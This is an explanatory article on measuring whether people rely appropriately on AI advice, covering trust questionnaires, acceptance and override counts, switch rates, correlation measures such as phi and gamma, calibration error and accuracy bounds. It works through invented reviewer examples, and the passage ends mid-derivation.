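# Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately: correlation, acceptances and overrides, switch rates and signal detection

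## What appropriate reliance means and what data are needed to measure it

Appropriate reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The idea applies wherever a system recommends and a person decides, such as when a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default before deciding on a loan, or a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Leaving the decision to a person only helps if that person notices bad recommendations. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure whether people do, and the same person can look careful on one measure and reckless on another. Overreliance is hardest to detect in people who look fine on average but accept the AI's rare, severe mistakes.

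Inappropriate reliance on automation predates modern AI. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe pilots who failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In a third example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The older literature calls failures like the first two misuse and failures like the third disuse. Work on AI advice mostly uses the terms overreliance, for accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, for rejecting right advice.

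### Why a trust questionnaire will not do

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals in a situation where they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is observable behaviour: whether the person follows the advice.

Lee and See take this distinction from a framework in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, describes the opposite case, in which people report low trust but follow the recommendations anyway because they are short of time or because their organisation expects it.

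Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between people's answers to trust questionnaires and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The weighted mean was r = .15, or about 2 per cent of the variance, so how much somebody claims to trust a system is almost no help in predicting how often they will follow it. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, but the .71 comes from an experiment with six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, again found a low correlation across people. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. A company that improves its system and then surveys its users will therefore probably overestimate how much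 their behaviour has changed.

Those reviews cover automation in general. With AI advice the link can be stronger, though still not strong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = .425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and agreement with the AI's recommendations, or about 18 per cent of the variance. It also reports negative correlations within each of its three conditions (two kinds of explanation, and none), which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure unless the conditions differed a great deal in both trust and agreement. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that students relied heavily on AI even though they complained, in interviews and think-aloud sessions, of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The paper attributes how much they used it more to social factors than to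 confidence in the AI's competence.

Questionnaires can still be useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and predicted people's intention to rely on it. According to the same review, a trust score alone, high or low, cannot establish good judgement.

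Even if trust scores correlated perfectly with how often people rely on a system, a trust questionnaire could not measure whether that reliance is appropriate. A trust score is one number for one person and one system, but whether reliance is appropriate depends on the individual case. Two people can report the same trust and accept the same number of recommendations, yet accept entirely different ones.

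Researchers cause some of the confusion. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies of "trust calibration" and studies of appropriate reliance measure largely the same thing, such as how often users go along with the AI. A paper with "trust" in its title may measure only behaviour, so readers have to check what it measured.

### The four counts

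*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines appropriate reliance in the usual way, as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Some authors dispute this definition because it judges a choice by its outcome. To apply the definition, an evaluator needs to know whether each recommendation was right and whether the person's final answer matched it. Sorting the decisions on both questions gives four counts.

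| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (the person catches the error) |

Most measures of reliance are calculated from these four cells or from a finer division of them. The two rows rarely hold similar numbers of decisions. If the AI is usually right, someone who accepts everything without reading it will have hundreds of decisions in the top left cell that look like appropriate reliance. Only the bottom row, where the AI is wrong, distinguishes that person from a careful one, and it contains fewer decisions.

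### One answer or two

"Accepts" in the table means only that the person's final answer matches the AI's. The advice may have had no effect, since the same cell includes both people who would have given that answer alone and people who gave it because of the AI.

Whether a study can tell these people apart depends on its design. In a one-stage protocol, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and answers once, which yields only the four counts. In a two-stage protocol, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or several AIs, used this design. In each trial, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a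 plain-language explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read it. Finally, they made a second prediction and confidence rating.

Recording the initial answer splits each of the four cells in the table above in two. The overreliance cell, for example, includes both a reviewer who gave up the right answer for the AI's wrong one and a reviewer who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The advice misled only the first reviewer. Measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance require the initial answer because they use only cases where either the person or the AI starts out right, but not both.

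Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also use the person's own prediction to calculate how well the best possible combination of the person's information and the AI's would have done. An analyst can then compare the actual decisions with that benchmark.

A two-stage protocol makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which is unrealistic for the many workplaces that show both on the same screen. Guo and colleagues count this as an advantage because participants cannot then rely on the recommendation alone. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how much people rely on the recommendation when nobody makes them think first.

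Lee says a log should record, for each decision, the right answer, the person's initial answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer, along with timestamps and, where available, confidence ratings. Without the initial answer, researchers can compute only the four counts (right and wrong AI answers, each accepted or overridden). If the right answer is missing, they can measure how often people agreed with the AI but not whether their reliance was appropriate.

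### What researchers measure in practice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) tallied the measures that recent studies use. From 729 search results they kept 22 peer-reviewed papers, all of which measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour.

| Measure | Studies, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Decision accuracy (share of final answers that are right) | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
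| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction (share of final answers that match the AI's) | 8 |
| Switch fraction (share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer) | 8 |

The count for switch fraction may be one too high, since the review's itemised list has seven studies. More importantly, Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider field must use those cruder measures more often than the counts show.

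Five of the 22 studies measured overreliance but not underreliance. This is risky because a participant who rejects every recommendation never overrelies on the AI and would get a perfect score in such a study.

Papers also sometimes use the same word for different calculations. The text of the review defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only right initial answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, as a share of all initial disagreements. A reviewer who starts out wrong and accepts a recommendation containing the same error is overreliant under the definition but not under the formula. Comparing "overreliance" across papers therefore requires checking the denominator first.

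Twenty of the studies used a two-stage protocol and four a one-stage protocol, with two using both. Twenty studies relied on novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The tasks included judging hotel reviews, identifying birds, solving mazes and a few medical tasks. A crowd worker who misidentifies a bird loses very little, so these experiments are weak evidence about how professionals behave when a mistake could seriously harm someone. None of the seven measures in the table accounts for how much harm a wrong recommendation would do.

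### Three invented reviewers

An invented example shows why that matters. An AI system makes recommendations on 1,000 decisions. Each decision has two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. The system is right on 950 decisions and wrong on 50. Of the 50 wrong recommendations, 40 are minor errors and 10 are severe failures, which do far more harm if accepted. Three reviewers, A, B and C, each work through all 1,000 decisions.

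| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 950) | 930 | 930 | 950 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| – minor errors caught (of 40) | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| – severe failures caught (of 10) | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| – severe failures accepted | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Reviewer C accepts everything. A and B both do some checking, and their four counts are identical, so any measure computed only from those counts gives them the same score. But A lets through one severe failure, while B lets through nine, nearly as many as C.

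### The record of right answers

In the example somebody knows which 50 recommendations were wrong. In practice that knowledge is often the weakest part of the data.

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, contrast laboratory tasks with the decisions that AI tools support in the field. Laboratory participants estimate house prices or the nutrients in a plate of food, and the researcher can look up the answer. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant cares about something like the risk to society, which nobody observes directly. The record holds a proxy, such as whether police later re-arrested the person. Guerdan and colleagues call the gap between the proxy and what the decision-maker cares about *outcome measurement error*, and show how it can make good overrides look like underreliance.

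Their clearest case concerns young defendants. Risk tools commonly rate them as high risk because youth is correlated with re-arrest. Judges sometimes override these ratings because they regard youth as reducing culpability. If reliance is scored against re-arrest, such a judge is counted as rejecting correct advice, even though the tool does not assess culpability. An organisation that accepted this result might then train its judges to correct their "underreliance", which here would mean training them to ignore culpability.

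Past decisions also distort the data by changing the outcomes that get recorded. Suppose a social worker investigates a high-risk family, the family gets support, and no abuse follows. The case is recorded as a high-risk family with a good outcome, and a model trained on such data will underestimate the risk for the families that intervention helped most. A social worker who later overrides the low score and intervenes may look underreliant, even though intervening is the right decision.

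Sometimes the decision itself prevents the outcome from being observed. Courts observe re-arrest only among defendants whom judges released, and lenders observe default only on loans they granted. Guerdan and colleagues call this the problem of *selective labels*. When an override keeps a defendant in detention, no one can observe whether the defendant would have been re-arrested if released, so no one can check whether the override was right.

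Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make people's reliance on AI look better than it was. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports to investigate, uses placement in foster care within two years as its proxy for abuse and neglect. If the tool rates a child as low risk and staff do not investigate, the child may suffer serious abuse without being placed in foster care. The data would then show that the tool was right and that staff were right to accept its advice, so this severe failure would be counted in the top left cell of the table.

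Small errors in the record badly distort measured overreliance when wrong recommendations are scarce. If the record mislabels just 2 per cent of reviewer A's 950 right recommendations as wrong, 19 decisions move into the bottom row, which grows from 50 to 69. More than a quarter of the supposed AI errors would then be correct recommendations. A rightly accepted nearly all of those 19, so A's apparent overreliance rises from 25 decisions to about 44, although A's behaviour has not changed.

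When correct answers arrive late or cost too much to establish for every case, Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or using proxy signals such as disagreements between the person and the AI. Sampling can work if the sample includes recommendations that people accepted. Disagreements are a poor guide to overreliance. Reviewer C never disagrees with the AI, so a log of C's disagreements would contain none of the 50 errors that C accepted.

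Some decisions have no right answer to record, even later. Benk and Sokol argue that measuring calibrated trust presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the AI's output is correct. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The advice was correct about distance, but that does not settle whether following it was a good decision. Passi and colleagues raise a related difficulty with generative AI, whose output may be partly right. A four-count table can be filled in only if every recommendation is either correct or incorrect and someone can determine which.

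## Correlation between reliance and AI performance

Trust in an AI system is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. One way to look for a match is to check whether trust and performance rise and fall together. Researchers usually quantify this with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

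Each data point pairs a value x, such as trust, with a value y, such as the system's accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. The correlation is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

Studies of reliance use this formula to answer at least four different questions, depending on what each pair of values describes.

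| Each pair describes | x | y | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Trust score, or how much the person uses the system | The person's task performance | Do people who trust or use the system more perform better? |
| A system | Average trust among its users | The system's accuracy | Do people, on average, trust better systems more? |
| A period of time | One person's trust rating | The system's reliability in that period | Does this person's trust follow the system's reliability? |
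| A decision | 1 if the person accepts the advice, 0 if not | 1 if the advice is right, 0 if not | Does this person accept right advice more often than wrong advice? |

A high value for one of these correlations implies little about the others. Only the decision-by-decision version measures appropriate reliance directly.

### Perfect correlation with constant overtrust

Suppose somebody rates their trust in four AI systems at 70, 80, 90 and 100 out of 100, and the systems are right 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time. The correlation between trust and accuracy is 1, yet this person overtrusts every system by 30 points. Pearson's formula subtracts each variable's average before comparing them, so a constant gap between trust and accuracy has no effect on the result. It also divides by each variable's standard deviation, so the correlation doesn't show how much trust changes as accuracy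 changes. Somebody who rates their trust in the same systems at 60, 61, 62 and 63 also gets r = 1.

Much of the literature has this problem even where it does not use correlations. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. Researchers most often compared average trust in a reliable system with average trust in an unreliable one, and inferred that trust was calibrated if the reliable system scored higher. For example, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports average trust of 3.14 for high-reliability automation and 2.30 for low-reliability automation. People clearly noticed the difference, but comparing averages cannot show whether 2.30 was still too much trust for the worse system or 3.14 too little for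 the better one.

The obvious remedy is to subtract. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for monitoring trust while people use an AI system, defines the gap at time t as

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If the gap is larger than a chosen threshold, the person overtrusts the system, and if it is below minus the threshold, the person undertrusts it. Anything in between counts as calibrated. With a threshold of 10 points, the person with the perfect correlation overtrusts all four systems. *CRiDiT* recommends a lower threshold where the risks are higher.

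Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured distances of this kind in an experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions and used sliders to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers calculated how far these ratings lay from several benchmarks of the system's performance. They found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but participants saw only 15 cases and the models of calibration over time did not fit reliably. Which cases a participant saw explained far more of the variation in calibration than what the researchers had told them about the system beforehand.

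Trust ratings for individual predictions were closest to the accuracy that participants had experienced, while scores on a 30-item trust questionnaire were mostly closest to the system's recall (the share of melanomas it detected). The same participants could therefore look calibrated or miscalibrated depending on which trust measure and benchmark an analyst chose.

The difference between trust and performance is meaningful only if both are measured on the same scale. A score of 3.9 on a five-point questionnaire doesn't convert naturally to percentage accuracy, and a 70 on a trust slider may not mean that the person expects the AI to be right 70 per cent of the time. Ventura and colleagues' data are somewhat reassuring about sliders, because ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at .87 to .93, which suggests that participants treated them as nearly the same thing. *Quantifying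 Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game that would avoid the problem for reliance. Players sort puzzle pieces with a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of them in time, and choose what percentage of the work to give it. Reliance and capability would then both be percentages of the same work.

The best argument for correlation is that it does not need a shared scale. Changing the units of either variable leaves r unchanged, so researchers can compare a questionnaire with an accuracy rate without deciding what level of trust is right. Correlation also uses the full detail of a trust rating, whereas a cut-off between "trusts" and "does not trust" would discard most of it. Researchers who want to know whether somebody's trust responds to a system that gets better and worse over months can reasonably start by computing r, as long as they check the level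 of trust separately wherever the scales allow it.

However, a reviewer with a gap of zero can still accept severe failures, because knowing how often a system is wrong does not tell them which recommendations to reject. The invented reviewer C, who accepts all 1,000 recommendations, might rate their trust in the system at 95 out of 100. The system is right 95 per cent of the time, so C's trust is perfectly calibrated, but C still accepts every severe failure.

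### Averages that describe nobody

A correlation across systems can be perfect even if hardly anyone follows the pattern individually. In this invented example, three people rate their trust in four systems.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Jo's trust | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Kim's trust | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Max's trust | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
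| Average trust | 55 | 62 | 68 | 75 |

Average trust rises in a straight line with accuracy, so r = 1. But Jo greatly overreacts, Kim never reacts, and Max trusts the worst system most. An organisation that looked only at the averages would conclude that its staff could tell good systems from bad ones.

People differ in how much their trust shifts when automation changes. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) investigated why, using an experiment in which 225 people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Many studies cannot detect such differences because each participant sees only one experimental condition, as in 49 of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed. If the conditions differ in reliability, no participant rates both a good system and a bad one, so the study cannot measure how each person's trust responds to the change.

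Averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. In the experiment with average trust of 3.14 and 2.30, the standard deviations were about 0.7. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the low-reliability automation would trust it more than a randomly chosen user of the high-reliability automation trusted theirs about one time in five.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Across the aviators, neither general propensity to trust technology nor trust in this automation predicted how they used it. However, each 10 per cent increase in the time the automation was switched on corresponded to 1.06 more points on the task score.

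That second result, a positive correlation between use and performance, mainly shows that the automation was useful on average, not that people relied on it appropriately. Automation that is right most of the time will usually improve the scores of people who use it more, including people who leave it on while it fails. The correlation would probably be positive even in a group where everyone either behaved like reviewer C or ignored the system.

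Pooling can even reverse the sign of a correlation. This may explain why the correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is positive overall but negative within each condition. If one kind of explanation raised both trust and agreement for everyone who saw it, the pooled correlation would be positive even though, among people who saw the same explanation, those who trusted more agreed less.

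### Following one person over time

Measuring the same person repeatedly avoids the problem of pooling if the analyst calculates each person's correlation before averaging. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) asked participants whether images contained more blue or more orange squares. After they answered, an automated aid gave its own answer, and they could then change theirs. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

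Among the 80 people in the analysis, average trust stayed flat in both groups, but participants became more willing to switch to the aid's answer as it improved and less willing as it got worse. The effect was small, and although the two trends differed significantly from each other, neither was significant on its own. Someone who correlated only the trust ratings with reliability would have concluded that people failed to notice the change.

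An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues set out to extend, shows a worse problem. It used the same two patterns of reliability over 300 trials, and trust fell in both groups, possibly because of boredom. In the group whose automation deteriorated, trust was positively correlated with reliability, which looks like good calibration. In the group whose automation improved, the same decline in trust produced a negative correlation. Any steady drift in trust will correlate with reliability that moves in only one direction, so a study of whether trust tracks reliability should make reliability rise and fall several times.

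Benk and Sokol note that, in the literature on automation, trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. A correlation between the two therefore cannot show that trust is calibrated. Wischnewski and colleagues give examples of other causes of trust, such as a system's reputation or its humanlike appearance. If a company's better AI products also have better reputations, its customers' trust may correlate strongly with quality even if none of them has checked an answer.

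In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether well-calibrated trust helps people in a security-screening task where the reliability of an automated aid changed over time. They measured calibration in three ways: how accurately people judged the aid's reliability, how much those judgements changed when reliability changed, and how much their trust changed. None of the three was strongly associated with how well people did the task or with whether they spotted the aid's errors.

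Part of the explanation may be a limitation that Merritt and colleagues point out in the third measure, which they call *trust sensitivity*. Somebody whose trust swings dramatically with the aid's reliability may be overreacting. A more basic reason to expect weak associations is that all three measures concern the aid's reliability over many images, whereas spotting an error means noticing that the aid is wrong about a particular image. A screener could know that the aid's reliability had dropped from 90 to 70 per cent and still not know which bags it had got wrong.

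### Decision by decision: the phi coefficient

To find out whether somebody accepts the right recommendations, an analyst can correlate acceptance with correctness across that person's decisions. Both variables are then either 0 or 1. As Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*, Pearson's r on data of this kind is the *phi coefficient*. Their field studies how well people judge their own answers, so they correlate a person's confidence with whether the person was right, but the arithmetic is identical. With the four counts from the first section, it simplifies to

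$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where a is the number of right recommendations accepted, b right ones overridden, c wrong ones accepted and d wrong ones overridden. For reviewer A this is (930 × 25 − 20 × 25) / √(950 × 50 × 955 × 45), or about 0.50.

Phi has real advantages over the correlations that use trust ratings. It concerns behaviour, it needs only a one-stage protocol, and it takes both kinds of mistake into account, so a reviewer cannot get a high score by rejecting everything. Its main weakness is that it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Phi can also be written as

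$$\phi=(h-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

where h is the catch rate, f the needless override rate, p the error base rate and q the share of all recommendations that the person overrides. Reviewer A catches 50 per cent of errors and needlessly overrides 20 of 950 right recommendations, or about 2.1 per cent. The table below keeps those two rates fixed and changes only how often the AI is wrong. Its last column does the same for a reviewer who catches every error, with A's needless override rate.

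| Share of advice that is wrong | Share of A's overrides that are justified | Phi for A | Phi for a reviewer who catches every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 56% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.5% | 11% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Phi falls because, when AI errors are rare, even a low rate of needless overrides produces more bad overrides than good ones. As a result, a reviewer who catches every error from an AI that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time scores lower than one who catches only half the errors from an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If a company upgraded its AI and cut the error rate from 5 to 0.5 per cent, A's phi would drop by more than half, even though A would be just as good at telling right advice from wrong.

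The same dependence makes laboratory results hard to apply to the workplace. Wischnewski and colleagues describe experiments with systems that are 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. A phi of 0.5 measured in such an experiment is not a sensible target for staff whose AI makes one error in 200.

Research on metacognition gives further reasons for caution about phi. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. Phi rose by an average of 1.34 standard deviations when the task got easier, though there is little reason to think that easier images make people better at judging themselves. It also rose by about 0.8 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the confidence ratings to be higher overall. If reliance data behave similarly, two reviewers who are equally good at recognising bad advice could get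 different phis because one had easier cases or was generally more willing to accept advice. Signal detection measures such as d' are meant to separate ability from willingness to accept.

Rahnev also found that scores based on 50 trials were unstable. When he calculated each person's score once from the odd trials and once from the even ones, the two scores correlated at .42 on average across the 17 measures, compared with .86 with 100 trials. Phi calculated from a few dozen decisions is therefore a poor basis for comparing reviewers.

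### Rank correlation and the problem of ties

The most common correlation in metacognition research is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which uses only the order of values. Applied to reliance, it pairs every right recommendation with every wrong one. A pair is *concordant* if the person accepted the right recommendation and overrode the wrong one, and *discordant* if they did the reverse. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, give the standard formula, in which C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs:

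$$\gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Reviewer A has 930 × 25 = 23,250 concordant pairs and 20 × 25 = 500 discordant ones, so gamma is 0.96. Unlike phi, gamma stays at 0.96 whether 50, 5 or 0.5 per cent of the advice is wrong, as long as A's catch rate and needless override rate stay the same.

However, gamma ignores the half of the 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs in which A treated both recommendations alike. In nearly all of these ties, A accepted both the right recommendation and the wrong one, so gamma discards most of the evidence of overreliance. Consider a reviewer who accepts 999 of the 1,000 recommendations and overrides one, which happens to be wrong. This reviewer has 950 concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so gamma is 1, its maximum, even though the reviewer missed 49 of the 50 errors. Phi for the same reviewer is 0.14.

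Higham and Higham show that ties also distort gamma in ordinary confidence data. In their example, one set of ratings gives a gamma of .904 when sorted into ten bins, .915 with five and .932 with two. They correct for this by calculating gamma from the area under a curve used in signal detection theory, which in effect counts each tie as half concordant and half discordant. With accept-or-override data, this version equals the catch rate minus the needless override rate, which is 0.48 for A and 0.02 for the reviewer who caught one error. It is the better choice for anyone who wants a rank correlation for reliance.

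Phi and the standard gamma are undefined for somebody who always accepts or always overrides the AI's answer. Reviewer C never overrides, so the denominator of each formula is zero. The same happens for everybody if the AI makes no mistakes during the study. Researchers tend to drop participants who have no score. *Effects of Age-Related Stereotype Threat on Metacognition* left out of its gamma analysis one participant whose bets never varied. Losing one person may do little harm in a memory experiment, but in a study of reliance, dropping everybody without a score removes the most overreliant people, those who accept everything, from the average phi. A study should therefore report how many participants had no score and whether they always accepted or always overrode.

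### Using the AI's confidence in place of its correctness

Phi requires a record of right answers, which may be late, expensive or missing. The AI's stated confidence is available immediately, so some researchers instead test whether people accept advice more often when the AI is more confident. This amounts to Pearson's r with acceptance (0 or 1) as x and the stated confidence as y. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, object that an AI's confidence may not reflect whether it is correct. They point out that many studies using this approach found better-calibrated reliance but no improvement in people's final decisions.

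An evaluator can at least check the AI's confidence on past cases. A standard measure is the *expected calibration error*, which Ma and colleagues apply to people's confidence in their own answers:

$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m)-conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If an AI makes 100 predictions at 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

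An AI with a low calibration error can still make confident mistakes. If it gives 95 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right, its calibration error is zero, but it also gave 95 per cent confidence for each of its 50 mistakes. Ventura and colleagues put one confident but incorrect prediction into every set of 15 that they showed to participants. A confidence-based measure would count a participant who accepted that prediction as relying on the AI appropriately.

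None of these correlations accounts for how much harm an error does. Reviewers A and B have the same four counts, so both get a phi of 0.50 and a gamma of 0.96, although A accepts one severe failure and B accepts nine. Correlating acceptance with the AI's confidence can even give B the higher score. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent confident when it is right, 60 per cent confident in its minor errors and 95 per cent confident in its severe failures. The correlation is then 0.31 for A and 0.54 for B, because B mostly overrides the low-confidence minor errors and accepts the high-confidence severe ones.

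## Accuracy of acceptances and overrides, decision by decision

A correlation combines the four counts into one number, which makes it hard to see what a reviewer got wrong. Percentages calculated directly from the counts are easier to interpret, but an evaluator has to choose which total to divide by. For the invented reviewer A, 97.4 per cent of the accepted recommendations were right, but the reviewer also accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

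| Measure | Calculation | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of acceptances | Right recommendations accepted ÷ all acceptances | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of overrides | Wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all overrides | 55.6% | undefined |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations | 50% | 100% |
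| Underreliance rate | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | 2.1% | 0% |

The overreliance rate is 100 per cent minus the catch rate, and the underreliance rate is the needless override rate under another name.

When the AI is usually right, the accuracy of acceptances is high for almost everybody. C accepts everything unread and scores 95 per cent, because C's acceptances are as accurate as the AI. The accuracy of overrides, by contrast, can look low even for somebody who overrides well. Only 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, so somebody who overrode at random would be right 5 per cent of the time. A's 55.6 per cent is 11 times that, though it looks little better than a coin toss. Like gamma, the accuracy of overrides is perfect for somebody who correctly overrides one recommendation and accepts everything else, including the other 49 errors.

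Different people need different figures. A client whose lawyer has approved an AI-drafted document wants to know how often approved documents are right, which is the accuracy of acceptances. A court deciding whether lawyers' review is an adequate safeguard needs to know what share of the AI's errors lawyers catch. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, considers this catch rate more critical than the other rate that describes appropriate reliance, which is how often people accept correct output.

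Williams also explains why the catch rate is hard to measure in legal work. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation and find that the case does not exist. But if the AI leaves out a precedent that should have decided the matter, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. A catch rate based on fabricated citations alone would therefore probably be too high.

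The overreliance rate distinguishes A from B only if an evaluator calculates it separately by severity. A accepts 10 per cent of the severe failures, and B accepts 90 per cent. Somebody has to label the severe failures first, and in this example the rate for them is based on only ten decisions.

### Why final accuracy says so little about checking

Final accuracy is an obvious way to judge whether a person and an AI make good decisions together. When each decision has two possible answers, it depends on the catch rate h, the needless override rate f and the error base rate p:

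$$\text{final accuracy}=(1-p)(1-f)+p\,h$$

An AI working alone has an accuracy of 1 − p, so a reviewer improves on it by

$$p\,h-(1-p)f$$

For A this is 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.021, or half a percentage point. A catches 25 errors that C accepts, but loses most of that benefit by overriding 20 correct recommendations.

Ranking reviewers by final accuracy can even put the careless one first. If an upgraded AI were wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, and A's catch rate and needless override rate stayed the same, A's final accuracy would be 97.7 per cent, while that of C, who reads nothing, would be 99.5 per cent.

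If every error is equally harmful, C does produce better decisions in that example, and A should override less. But C provides no protection against the errors that remain, and accuracy gives an uncaught severe failure the same weight as one needless override.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how final accuracy depends on how much advice people accept and how well they choose which advice to accept. Their framework covers decisions with two possible answers and needs only a one-stage protocol. Let m be the percentage of recommendations that are right and s the percentage that the person accepts. Their result for the possible range of final accuracy comes to

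$$|m+s-100|\;\le\;\text{final accuracy}\;\le\;100-|m-s|$$

If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and somebody accepts 70 per cent of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40 per cent, if they override only correct advice, to 100 per cent, if they override only wrong advice. The range narrows as the AI improves. At any given acceptance rate, the highest and lowest possible accuracy differ by at most 60 points when the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, 10 points at 95 per cent, and 1 point at 99.5 per cent.

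The framework also shows when a reviewer cannot be more accurate than the AI. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who accepts less than 90 per cent of its advice will be less accurate than the AI alone. Even if they catch every error, they must make more bad overrides than good ones.

Their most useful result concerns people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. Such a person accepts the same share of both, so their expected accuracy is

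$$(100-m)+(2m-100)\frac{s}{100}$$

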